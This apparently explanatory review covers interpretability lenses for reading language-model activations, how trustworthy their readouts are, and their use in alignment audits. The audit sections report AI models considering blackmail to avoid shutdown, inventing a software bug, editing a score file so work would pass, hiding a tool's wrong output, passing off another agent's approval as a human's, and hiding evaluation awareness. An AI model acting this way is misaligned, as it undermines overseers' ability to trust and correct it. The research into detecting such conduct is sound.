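The clearest example of unreadable information comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. When they gave a model a real past-tense sentence, the tense probe moved by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. In the same experiment, by contrast, they made "Python" more readable by telling a model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python.

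The probe was the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the property, minus the part that 25 lens vectors could account for. The remainder was enough to tell the tenses apart. If the probe's values are normally distributed with the same spread for both tenses, and the two averages are six standard deviations apart, a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify about 1 sentence in 740.

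The probe might be responding to verb endings, in which case the model may not have formed a general idea of the past. Even then, the low rank of "past" would be little reason to conclude that the model had not registered the tense. Models also seem to use this kind of information. In the earlier experiments, they continued past-tense passages correctly when "past" was absent from the readout, and broke lines at about the right length when the readout contained almost no numbers.

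A concept can also rank low because other words have a higher background score. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* reports this for photographs. In the part of the model that processes images, its lens ranked the same tokens near the top for different pictures, and the name of the object ranked below them. The paper corrected for this by subtracting the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before ranking. This correction takes little compute, so it is worth trying before attributing a low rank to the lens or the model.

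### How the R-lens changes the J-lens

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues left two explanations open. Early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may fail to read them because they are so far from the final layer. In August 2026, the R-lens researchers set out to test the second explanation.

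Software calculates a Jacobian by working backwards through the network and multiplying the derivatives of its components, so an error in approximating one component affects the results for every earlier layer. The R-lens averages over texts as the J-lens does, but it replaces three of the derivatives and leaves the model's own calculation unchanged. The replacements come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among the inputs that produced it.

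One change concerns normalisation, which divides a vector $x$ by its size $r(x)$. Doubling $x$ leaves the result unchanged, so the true derivative in the direction of $x$ itself is zero:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[\frac{x}{r(x)}\right] x = 0$$

A backward pass that uses this derivative drops any component along $x$, even though $x$ produced the entire output. The R-lens treats $r$ as a constant, so the result is $x/r$ instead of zero.

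Another change concerns SiLU, a function that many models apply inside their layers. It multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The true derivative is

$$\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z))$$

and the R-lens keeps only the $\sigma(z)$. At $z = -1.28$, the true derivative is about zero although the output is $-0.28$, while the R-lens uses 0.22, which reproduces the output when multiplied by $z$.

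The last change prevents double counting where a layer multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ for one and $2 \times 3 = 6$ for the other, or 12 in total. The R-lens halves both contributions, so they add up to 6.

Attention and the ordinary linear layers keep their usual derivatives. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, needed more adjustments. The researchers held the choice of sub-networks fixed. If a model had a sub-network that was always active, they also multiplied that sub-network's output by a constant and tried several values for the constant. If they chose the value by the R-lens's score, this could favour the R-lens on those models.

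With these changes, the R-lens no longer uses the model's true derivatives. So, unlike a J-lens vector, an R-lens vector does not describe the average effect of a small nudge on the model's output. Evidence that R-lens directions affect what the model does has to come from interventions.

### What the R-lens found

The researchers compared the two lenses on five of the six kinds of prompt from the J-lens benchmark, leaving out the sums. They measured pass@10 at each layer and averaged it over layers and kinds of prompt. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It scored higher on every other model, both over the first half of the layers and over all of them, and its lead grew with model size. The largest lead was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

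The individual readings show where the lead comes from:

| Token read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| sushi | Japan | appears at layer 2 | appears at layer 14 |
| Jordan | basketball | appears at layer 4 | appears at layer 20 |
| aganst | against | ranks first at layer 4 | never appears at this token |
| Verona | Italy | ranks first around layer 5 | ranks below 1,000th |

The R-lens also showed far fewer stray fragments in early layers. The researchers think these layers clearly contain something for a lens to read.

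The early activations do contain something a linear map can turn into relevant words, but that doesn't mean the model has started to work out the answer at layer 2. "Japan" goes with "sushi" whatever the question is, so the reading may be an association stored with the word. When the model processes "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it has not yet read "originated", and it has had only two layers to combine "sushi" with "country". This could be tested by applying the same map to the activation at "sushi" in "We had sushi for lunch". If "Japan" ranked just as high at layer 2, the reading would reflect the word rather than the question.

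Other early readings also seem to be words closely related to the current one. After "color", the R-lens showed the Chinese for "of color", and after "fourth" it showed "fifth".

The researchers also trained linear probes to tell ten items in a category apart, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the earliest layer where a probe was at least 99% accurate. They used this layer as a rough limit on how early a lens could be expected to identify a concept. The R-lens came closer to this limit than the J-lens did, and it identified landmarks at an earlier layer than the probes did. But a probe choosing between ten athletes might succeed using the name alone, so this test can't distinguish a stored association from a computation either.

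### What the R-lens ablations support

An association would still count as a step in the reasoning if later layers used it. To test this on 30 multihop questions, the researchers removed the component along the intermediate concept's R-lens vector at the second-to-last token of the prompt, and did the same for the J-lens and the logit lens. They edited only the first half of the layers in one version and all the layers in another. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the edit, had a language model grade them, and measured how far accuracy fell.

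Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing either of the other two directions. The only exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the edit covered just the first half of the layers.

These results don't test the reading of "Japan" at layer 2, because the second-to-last token of that question would be "originated" and the edit would leave the activation above "sushi" unchanged. They also don't isolate the effect of the earliest layers. In a model with 64 layers, the first half runs to layer 32, far beyond layer 14, where the J-lens also shows "Japan". The fall in accuracy could come from any layer in that half.

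These results do support a more limited conclusion that helps interpret a low J-lens score. At the position tested, the models' answers depended on something in the R-lens directions that the J-lens directions for the same words captured less of. This was true of most models even when the edit stopped halfway up, so the J-lens probably misses relevant content somewhere in the first half of the layers. Removing the same amount along the R-lens vector for a different country would help rule out the possibility that the edit changed the answers by damaging the model generally.

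Evidence also suggests that the model itself changes about a third of the way through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. For each mixture, they measured, without using a lens, whether the activation was closer to the first country's or the second's. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed near one country's activation and then switched sharply to the other's as the mixture changed.

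The two sets of results are compatible, because early layers could hold a word and its associations before the model settles on one interpretation. In the same experiment, even the J-lens could read an unmixed country name after only a few layers, although it couldn't read a maximally ambiguous mixture until 38% of the way through the layers.

### Concepts with no single-token name

A lens that ranks single tokens can't rank "black hole", however clearly the model represents it. A researcher can look for "black" instead, but failing to find it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the whole phrase.

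The template lens of Gurnee and colleagues gives a whole word or phrase its own direction. The researchers listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that led up to each one without using it. They ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the last position. With $\mu_w$ for the average for word $w$, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance over all the passages, the direction is

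$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable.

One test compared the J-lens and the template lens on 126 multihop prompts whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens found single-token concepts well, but its success rate fell sharply as the names got longer, and averaging its scores over a name's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. The same pattern appeared in a test that swapped concepts in 112 pairs, 53 with single-token names and 59 with longer ones. In one case, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did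 not.

This is unusually good evidence that a low score can result from gaps in the J-lens's vocabulary. The model represented these concepts and its answers depended on them, but the lens had no vectors for their full names.

For single-token concepts, neither lens was clearly better. On these prompts, the template lens was slightly worse at reading and modestly better at swapping. On the original set of 50, it was better at reading and worse at swapping.

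The template lens can still miss intermediates, because it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. If it showed "red" early on the Mars prompt, a low rank for "Mars" in the same layers wouldn't show that the model had reached the answer without first identifying the planet. The lens also doesn't reliably predict the output. Even when the model's next word was on the lens's list, it was in the lens's top ten at the final layer only 67% of the time.

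### When the list is the problem

A lens with a fixed list will miss any concept that isn't on the list. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, which builds a new list for each prompt. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them in light of the original text. It then places each candidate in a fixed prompt with an instruction to keep the concept in mind, followed by "The capital of France is Paris." It subtracts the usual background from the activations over that last sentence and uses the result as the candidate's representation. It compares this representation with the original activation and ranks the candidates together with ordinary tokens.

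To check the representations, the researchers took 500 single-token words and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The representation that Concept Lens built from the two pieces was closest to the J-lens vector for the original word 98.0–99.8% of the time. Using only the first piece, or the average of the two, matched the original word at most 66.8% of the time.

The main test used 2,400 prompts with multi-token intermediates on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A concept counted as found if it ranked in the top ten at any layer in a middle band. The ranges are across models:

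| Method | Concept was a candidate | Found | Found when the researchers added it to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 30.1–56.4% | 23.1–46.5% | 80.2–98.8% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 43.0–75.5% | 40.3–61.9% | 81.8–95.9% |
| Template lens | 25.7% | 19.9–23.5% | 67.5–80.8% |

On average, Concept Lens found 36.6% of the concepts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, while the template lens found 21.7%. Even after the researchers extended it to 38,400 entries, the template lens's list contained only 25.7% of the concepts. The lens found about five in six of those, so most of its misses were due to gaps in the list, not to the models.

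In the table, the R-lens also improved Concept Lens by 15.2 to 24.2 percentage points. A hit at any layer in the band counted, so the R-lens does more than show the same concepts at earlier layers. The improvement didn't grow with model size. It was largest on a 14-billion-parameter model and only 15.3 points on the 70-billion one.

Concept Lens could be solving the puzzle again instead of reading the activation, because the model sees the original text when it proposes candidates. Given that text and the correct first token, the models completed 89.9% of the concepts. A concept's presence among the candidates is therefore weak evidence that the activation contained it. The ranking is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose each candidate. When the researchers kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation with one from a paired prompt,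 the ranking shifted towards that prompt's concept.

Swaps along the Concept Lens directions also changed answers. With the J-lens version, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it in 15.7–59.0% of trials, depending on the model. This happened in at most 1.6% of trials with random directions of the same size, and in 1.4–9.8% with the template lens. The template lens did much better in the swaps on Claude, so its success may depend on the model, the prompts or the implementation.

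The oracle lens, also from Gurnee and colleagues, works without a list. It trains one model to propose phrases and another to turn phrases into directions, and rewards proposals whose directions add up to roughly the activation. When a user reported a dangerous dose of painkillers, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" But on average the phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance in activations (after rescaling), so this lens can also miss a lot. It also takes much more compute than Concept Lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* estimates 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to prepare one layer, compared with 0.1 hours to calibrate Concept Lens on Qwen3.6-27B when a J-lens already exists.

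### What can a researcher say after finding nothing?

A poor readout score is easy to overinterpret. Gurnee and colleagues gave J-lens readouts to an automated auditor and had it assess claims about what a model was representing. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model answered in Russian. The auditor had to decide whether the model already represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". It found no Russian tokens in the readouts there and answered no. But it had seen only the top 25 tokens at a single layer, so it could conclude only that the lens showed nothing Russian at that layer, not that the model had no such representation.

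The researchers counted "yes" as the correct answer. That answer came from a natural-language autoencoder, a system trained to describe activations in prose. Such a system can also be wrong, so the example doesn't prove that the lens missed something, but the auditor still didn't have enough evidence to answer "no".

How much a null result shows depends on how often the lens would have found the concept if the model had computed it. The formula for pass@$k$ makes this precise. As before, $c$ is the share of prompts on which the model computes the concept, and $s$ is the share of those on which the lens finds it. False hits can only raise the total, so

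$$c \leq \frac{\text{pass@}k}{s}$$

Suppose a researcher tests 50 prompts and gets no hits. The true hit rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. If the lens finds such concepts 60% of the time when the model computes them, the model computes them on at most about 10% of prompts. If the lens finds them only 10% of the time, the limit is about 60%, and the researcher has learned very little.

Estimating $s$ requires prompts on which the model is known to use a similar concept. Choosing these prompts by J-lens swaps would favour concepts that the J-lens can read, which would make the estimate too high. Choosing them by copying whole activations between prompts avoids this bias. The concepts compared should have names of similar length and be tested at the same layers and positions. Length matters because a lens that reliably finds "Mars" may still miss "black hole".

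The researcher can then report that the lens did not find Mars at the positions and layers tested, along with the estimate of how often it finds comparable concepts there. To conclude that the model didn't use Mars, the researcher needs an intervention, such as copying the whole activation at the word "is" in one layer from the Neptune prompt into the Mars prompt. If the model still answers "red", the answer probably doesn't depend on a planet at that position and layer, whether or not any lens can read one there. The model could still have used Mars at an earlier word.

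## Can readouts be trusted when nobody knows the right concept in advance?

On the Mars prompt, the researcher picks the word "Mars" before looking at the readout. An auditor looking for hidden aims has no word to pick in advance, so they scan the lists from a whole transcript for telling words, such as "secretly" or "fake". A good benchmark score is weak evidence that the auditor can trust the words they find, because the odds that the concept is present are very different in a benchmark and an audit.

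With $c$, $s$ and $f$ as before (the share of cases in which the model computes the concept, and the hit rates with and without the computation), the probability that a hit is correct is

$$\frac{c\,s}{c\,s + (1-c)\,f}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.1 in both uses. On a benchmark where the model computes the expected concept on 90% of the prompts, a hit is correct 99% of the time. In an audit where one transcript in 100 involves deception, a hit is correct 7% of the time.

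The benchmark score also barely depends on $f$. With these numbers, pass@k is 73%, and only one of those percentage points comes from false hits. If $f$ doubled, pass@k would rise to 74%, which looks like a slight improvement, but the share of the audit's alarms that are correct would fall from 7% to 4%.

### How many telling words appear by chance?

False hits are also likely to be more common in an audit, because the auditor looks in more places. Reading a 200-token prompt at 60 layers produces 12,000 ranked lists, one for each token at each layer. A word with a 0.1% chance of reaching the top ten in any one list will do so 12 times on average.

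Those appearances tend to cluster, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. If each accident lasts for six layers, the 12 appearances amount to two separate accidents on average, and the chance of at least one accident is about $1 - e^{-2} \approx 86\%$. A single accident can therefore keep a word in the list for six layers and look like a stable finding.

The auditor then picks out the interesting words after seeing them, which makes things worse. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words that would seem telling in an audit, and each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing prominently in a given transcript by accident. If the words are independent, the chance that at least one appears is

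$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

An auditor who finds "sabotage" could truthfully report that this word had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. But they would have been just as interested in "trap" or "blackmail", so the chance of finding at least one interesting word was higher than that.

A second transcript of the same behaviour can fix this part of the problem. If the auditor looks only for "sabotage" in it, the chance of an accidental match is back to 1 in 1,000. But a second transcript doesn't help with words that the topic raises every time. Programmers use "mock" and "dummy" for stand-ins when testing code, so these words could appear in many innocent coding transcripts. To rule this out, the auditor needs a mismatched-prompt control with innocent transcripts on the same topic.

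### Readouts in alignment audits

Gurnee and colleagues read J-lens lists from six evaluations of Claude models. Only the first of these findings led to an ablation.

| What happened | Words in the readouts | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 found material it could use for blackmail | leverage, threatening, fake, fictional | Yes, of words such as "fake" |
| Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results | fake, injection, fraud, poison | No |
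| Opus 4.6 invented a software bug and presented it as real | panic, fake | No |
| Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic | No |
| Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output without saying so | hiding, secret | No |
| Opus 4.6 passed off another agent's approval as a human's | fake, fraud, unsafe | No |

In the blackmail scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, and "murder" and "solution" just before its answer. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion. The emails could account for some of these words, since "scandal" fits an affair whether or not the model is considering coercion. In 180 unedited runs on six prompts of this kind, the model never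 attempted blackmail, so an auditor who used the words to predict blackmail would have been wrong.

The ablation targeted a different group of words. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt, so the researchers suspected that the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. They collected 28 tokens with similar meanings, all of which had reached the top 20 somewhere in the readouts of the six prompts, and removed their lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

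The researchers picked these words after seeing the readouts, but this is a minor problem here, because they picked them by meaning and the ablation could still have had no effect on blackmail. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* raises a more serious problem. The ablation may only stop the model from writing words such as "test", and not having written that it is in a test may change how the model behaves afterwards. According to the review, the ablation probably still has some effect beyond this, because the unedited model didn't attempt blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

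The published rates allow a rough check of that argument. About 52 unedited runs contained no mention of a test. If leaving out the mention were enough to produce the 7% blackmail rate, the chance of no blackmail attempts in those 52 runs would be about 2%. Those runs may have differed in other ways, so ablating 28 unrelated but equally prominent words would be a better check.

The other five cases are harder to assess. The transcripts already showed what the model had done, which makes it easy to interpret the words to match. In the case of the tool's wrong output, "hiding" appeared before that output arrived. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Someone who saw only the word could easily have thought the model was planning to conceal something.

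The search results best show what open-ended reading can add. The model had chosen to look up recent interpretability research, and the tester returned false reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention them and made up some research progress instead. The words "injection" and "poison" in the readout suggested that it had taken the reports for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate a model. The review's author would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading.

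Gurnee and colleagues also read two models that they knew had hidden aims, the one whose readouts contained "reward" and "bias" and the one whose readouts contained "secretly" and "trick". According to the review, the first result is impressive because many researchers had taken a while to uncover the model's aim to please reward models. But the review also warns that this kind of training may make a model think about its narrow subject all the time, which would make the words easier to find than in an ordinary model. It describes the second result as less impressive because general misalignment of that kind is probably easy to detect.

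The researchers did follow up one other finding with an ablation. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. After this training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its readouts, and ablating them largely reversed the improvement.

### Word lists as detectors

A researcher can avoid choosing words after seeing the readout by fixing a list in advance and measuring how strongly those words appear. But to find out how often this method is right, they need to know what the model recognised on each prompt, which they usually can't observe.

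*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* avoids this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it believes it is being tested. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught it to keep using the symbol but stop writing about tests in its reasoning. The symbol then appeared in 99.7% of its answers to one set of exam questions and 14.8% of those in ordinary conversations. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark the researchers checked.

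They fitted a J-lens to the original model, which had not been trained on the symbol, and used the lens to predict which answers would contain the symbol. They built 22 scores from the probability the lens gave to lists of words, averaged over layers 24 to 58. Some scores used one list alone, some subtracted the probability of 100 control words such as "recipe" and "bicycle", and some subtracted the probability of words about deployment, such as "customer" and "real", from that of words about evaluation. They calculated each score at 11 points, from the start of the user's message to 16 tokens into the answer.

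The best point was just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUROC (AUC) at that point. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Benchmark | "Fictional" and "simulation", minus control words | Evaluation words minus deployment words |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (ordinary conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with hints of a test) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
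| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The columns differ in their words as well as in what they subtract, so the gap between them can't show how much the subtraction helped. It is possible to work out what subtracting a control list should do, however. If each list's score is the logarithm of its total probability, with $E$ for the evaluation words, $C$ for the control words and $Z$ for the sum over the whole vocabulary, then

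$$\ln\frac{\sum_{w \in E} e^{s_w}}{Z} - \ln\frac{\sum_{w \in C} e^{s_w}}{Z} = \ln\sum_{w \in E} e^{s_w} - \ln\sum_{w \in C} e^{s_w}$$

$Z$ cancels, so the probability taken up by the rest of the vocabulary no longer matters. But an exam question will raise "test" and not "bicycle" whether or not the model concludes that someone is testing it, and unrelated control words can't remove that association. The constant advantage of common words matters less here than in a rank score, because it adds roughly the same amount on every prompt and AUC depends only on the order of the prompts.

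The 0.717 is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of 242 combinations of score and position using the same four benchmarks. As a baseline for their linear probes, they also tested 12 neutral directions and selected a layer for each. At this position, the 95th percentile of those directions had a median AUC of 0.692.

BBH shows that a high AUC can be very misleading. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's message, before the model had read the question, the evaluation-minus-deployment score had an AUC of 0.975 on BBH and 0.242 on WildChat. The two-word score had an AUC of 0.022 on BBH, which means it separated the two symbols almost perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order.

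The test may be somewhat unfair to the two-word list. The symbol correlated with the original model's remarks that a question looked like an exam (0.42) but hardly at all with its remarks that the user meant to test it (−0.09). "Fictional" and "simulation" suit an invented scenario like the blackmail one better than they suit a multiple-choice question. But other methods did no better. The best linear probe had a median of 0.661, and a model trained to answer questions about activations had 0.632.

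Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, report much higher figures for a different task, recognising dangerous requests. They compared 313 harmful requests with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. A harmless request might, for example, ask how to kill a frozen computer program. They counted how many of the J-lens's top 100 tokens at every layer, just before the answer, were on a list of 170 safety words such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot". A separate model graded the answers to the harmful requests.

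| Model | AUC for safety words | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |

The harmless requests are the control, which prevents the detector from succeeding just because a prompt contains an alarming word. Another of the study's word lists, which covered concrete harms with words such as "weapon" and "poison", had AUCs between 0.38 and 0.81, so the safety words did not simply reflect the topic of the requests.

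They may have been following the answer instead. A model that is about to write "I cannot help" has a good reason to rank "cannot" highly, whether or not it also represents danger. That would explain why the model without its refusal direction scored so low. The model with extra safety training looks like a counterexample, because it never refused outright and still scored 0.976. But Prosvirnin and colleagues report that its answers to dangerous questions always open by calling the request illegal, and "illegal" is on the list too. (They think the grader may have overstated this model's harmful answers, because it goes on to suggest alternatives at length.)

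A list of compliance words, such as "sure" and "guide", was even harder to interpret. On Gemma, these words were more common for harmful requests (AUC 0.662), even though the model refused 95.8% of those requests. The researchers attribute this to the vocabulary of polite refusals.

### A source of hypotheses

The review of Anthropic's paper concludes that the J-lens is useful but limited. It recommends running the lens early in an investigation to suggest explanations for odd behaviour, and treating its results as inconclusive evidence. The reviewer expects many false positives, both from the lens itself and from people misreading it, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any particular investigation, but thinks almost no existing interpretability method would do better by that standard. If the lens showed signs of evaluation awareness that a model hadn't mentioned, the reviewer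 would think such awareness moderately more likely.

The review's replication on Qwen3.6-27B was more mixed than its summary suggests. The multilingual and typo results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not, perhaps because the team made errors or the model was weaker. On multi-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Scores on the association prompts were poor, but the team counted them as a success because the test accepted only one word per prompt and they saw related words ranking high when they looked through the examples. They may well be right, since "celebrity" is a reasonable reading of a passage about fame. But they replaced a fixed criterion with a judgement made after seeing the lists, and an auditor faces the same problem.

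The team handled another discovery more carefully. While browsing readouts, they noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" after lines of poetry. They also found the tokens on crossword clues and puns, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. They then steered the model away from the tokens. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally pointed out the pun, but in a steered response the team picked as an example, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Over 50 runs per prompt, steering made the model less likely to recognise such contexts. But ablating the tokens did very little, and they also appeared fairly often in ordinary chats, so the team calls the result preliminary.

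A commenter on the review reported a check for false positives, apparently from the earlier test of whether a Qwen model had silently followed a hint. In that test, the lens scored 0.746 and the word-counting program 0.690, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. For the check, the commenter removed the hints from the questions but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The detector then scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659, which the commenter describes as chance.

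These figures appear to be AUCs, in which case the whole interval is above chance. The lens may have picked up something about the questions, such as their difficulty, that makes a model more likely to follow a hint. The result is still mildly encouraging, because most of the detector's advantage over guessing disappeared when the hints were removed. But it tests one fixed detector, and an auditor who can react to any word has many more ways to be wrong.

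### The case for a cheap first screen

A method can give poor evidence about any single transcript and still save a lot of work. In the invented audit from before, 100 of the 10,000 transcripts involve deception. The lens would flag 80 of those and 990 innocent ones. Most of the flags would be false, but an auditor would find 80% of the deceptive transcripts by reading 1,070 transcripts instead of 10,000.

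The lens also takes little compute. The review's team fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors, using four prompts. After that, a readout takes one pass through the prompt, and the model doesn't have to write an answer. The review suggests a language model could look through the top ten words at every position, so a person only has to check what it flags.

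Whether this works depends on the detector's accuracy. A detector that flags 80% of the true cases and 10% of the others would normally have an AUC of at least 0.85. The safety words exceeded that on five of the six models, but the best scores for unspoken evaluation awareness and silent hint-following were 0.717 and 0.746. Screening is also less efficient when the behaviour is rarer. If only one of the 10,000 transcripts involved deception, the auditor would still have to read about 1,000 and would have a 20% chance of missing the deceptive one.

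Prosvirnin and colleagues propose screening models instead of transcripts. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, and this can weaken its safety training. Under the proposal, they would compare the word counts before and after quantization, and hold back a version that gets worse until they had tested it further or repaired it. Storing weights in 8 bits changed the safety AUC by at most 0.011 on any model. With 4 bits, it fell by 0.041 on Qwen3-1.7B and rose by 0.086 on the model without its refusal direction, perhaps because the coarser weights partly undid the removal.

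Prosvirnin and colleagues also combine the safety and compliance scores into one measure, which fell on all three ordinary Qwen models at 4 bits. They regard such a fall as a warning that can come before any change in behaviour. However, none of the three models gave more harmful answers at 4 bits. The share of harmful answers fell from 20.4% to 18.8% on the smallest model and from 6.7% to 5.4% on the largest, and didn't change on the third. The falls in the combined measure could be early warnings or false alarms, and finding out which would take harder attacks on the same models. The researchers don't treat a pass as proof of safety either, and would still run behavioural tests on a model that passes.
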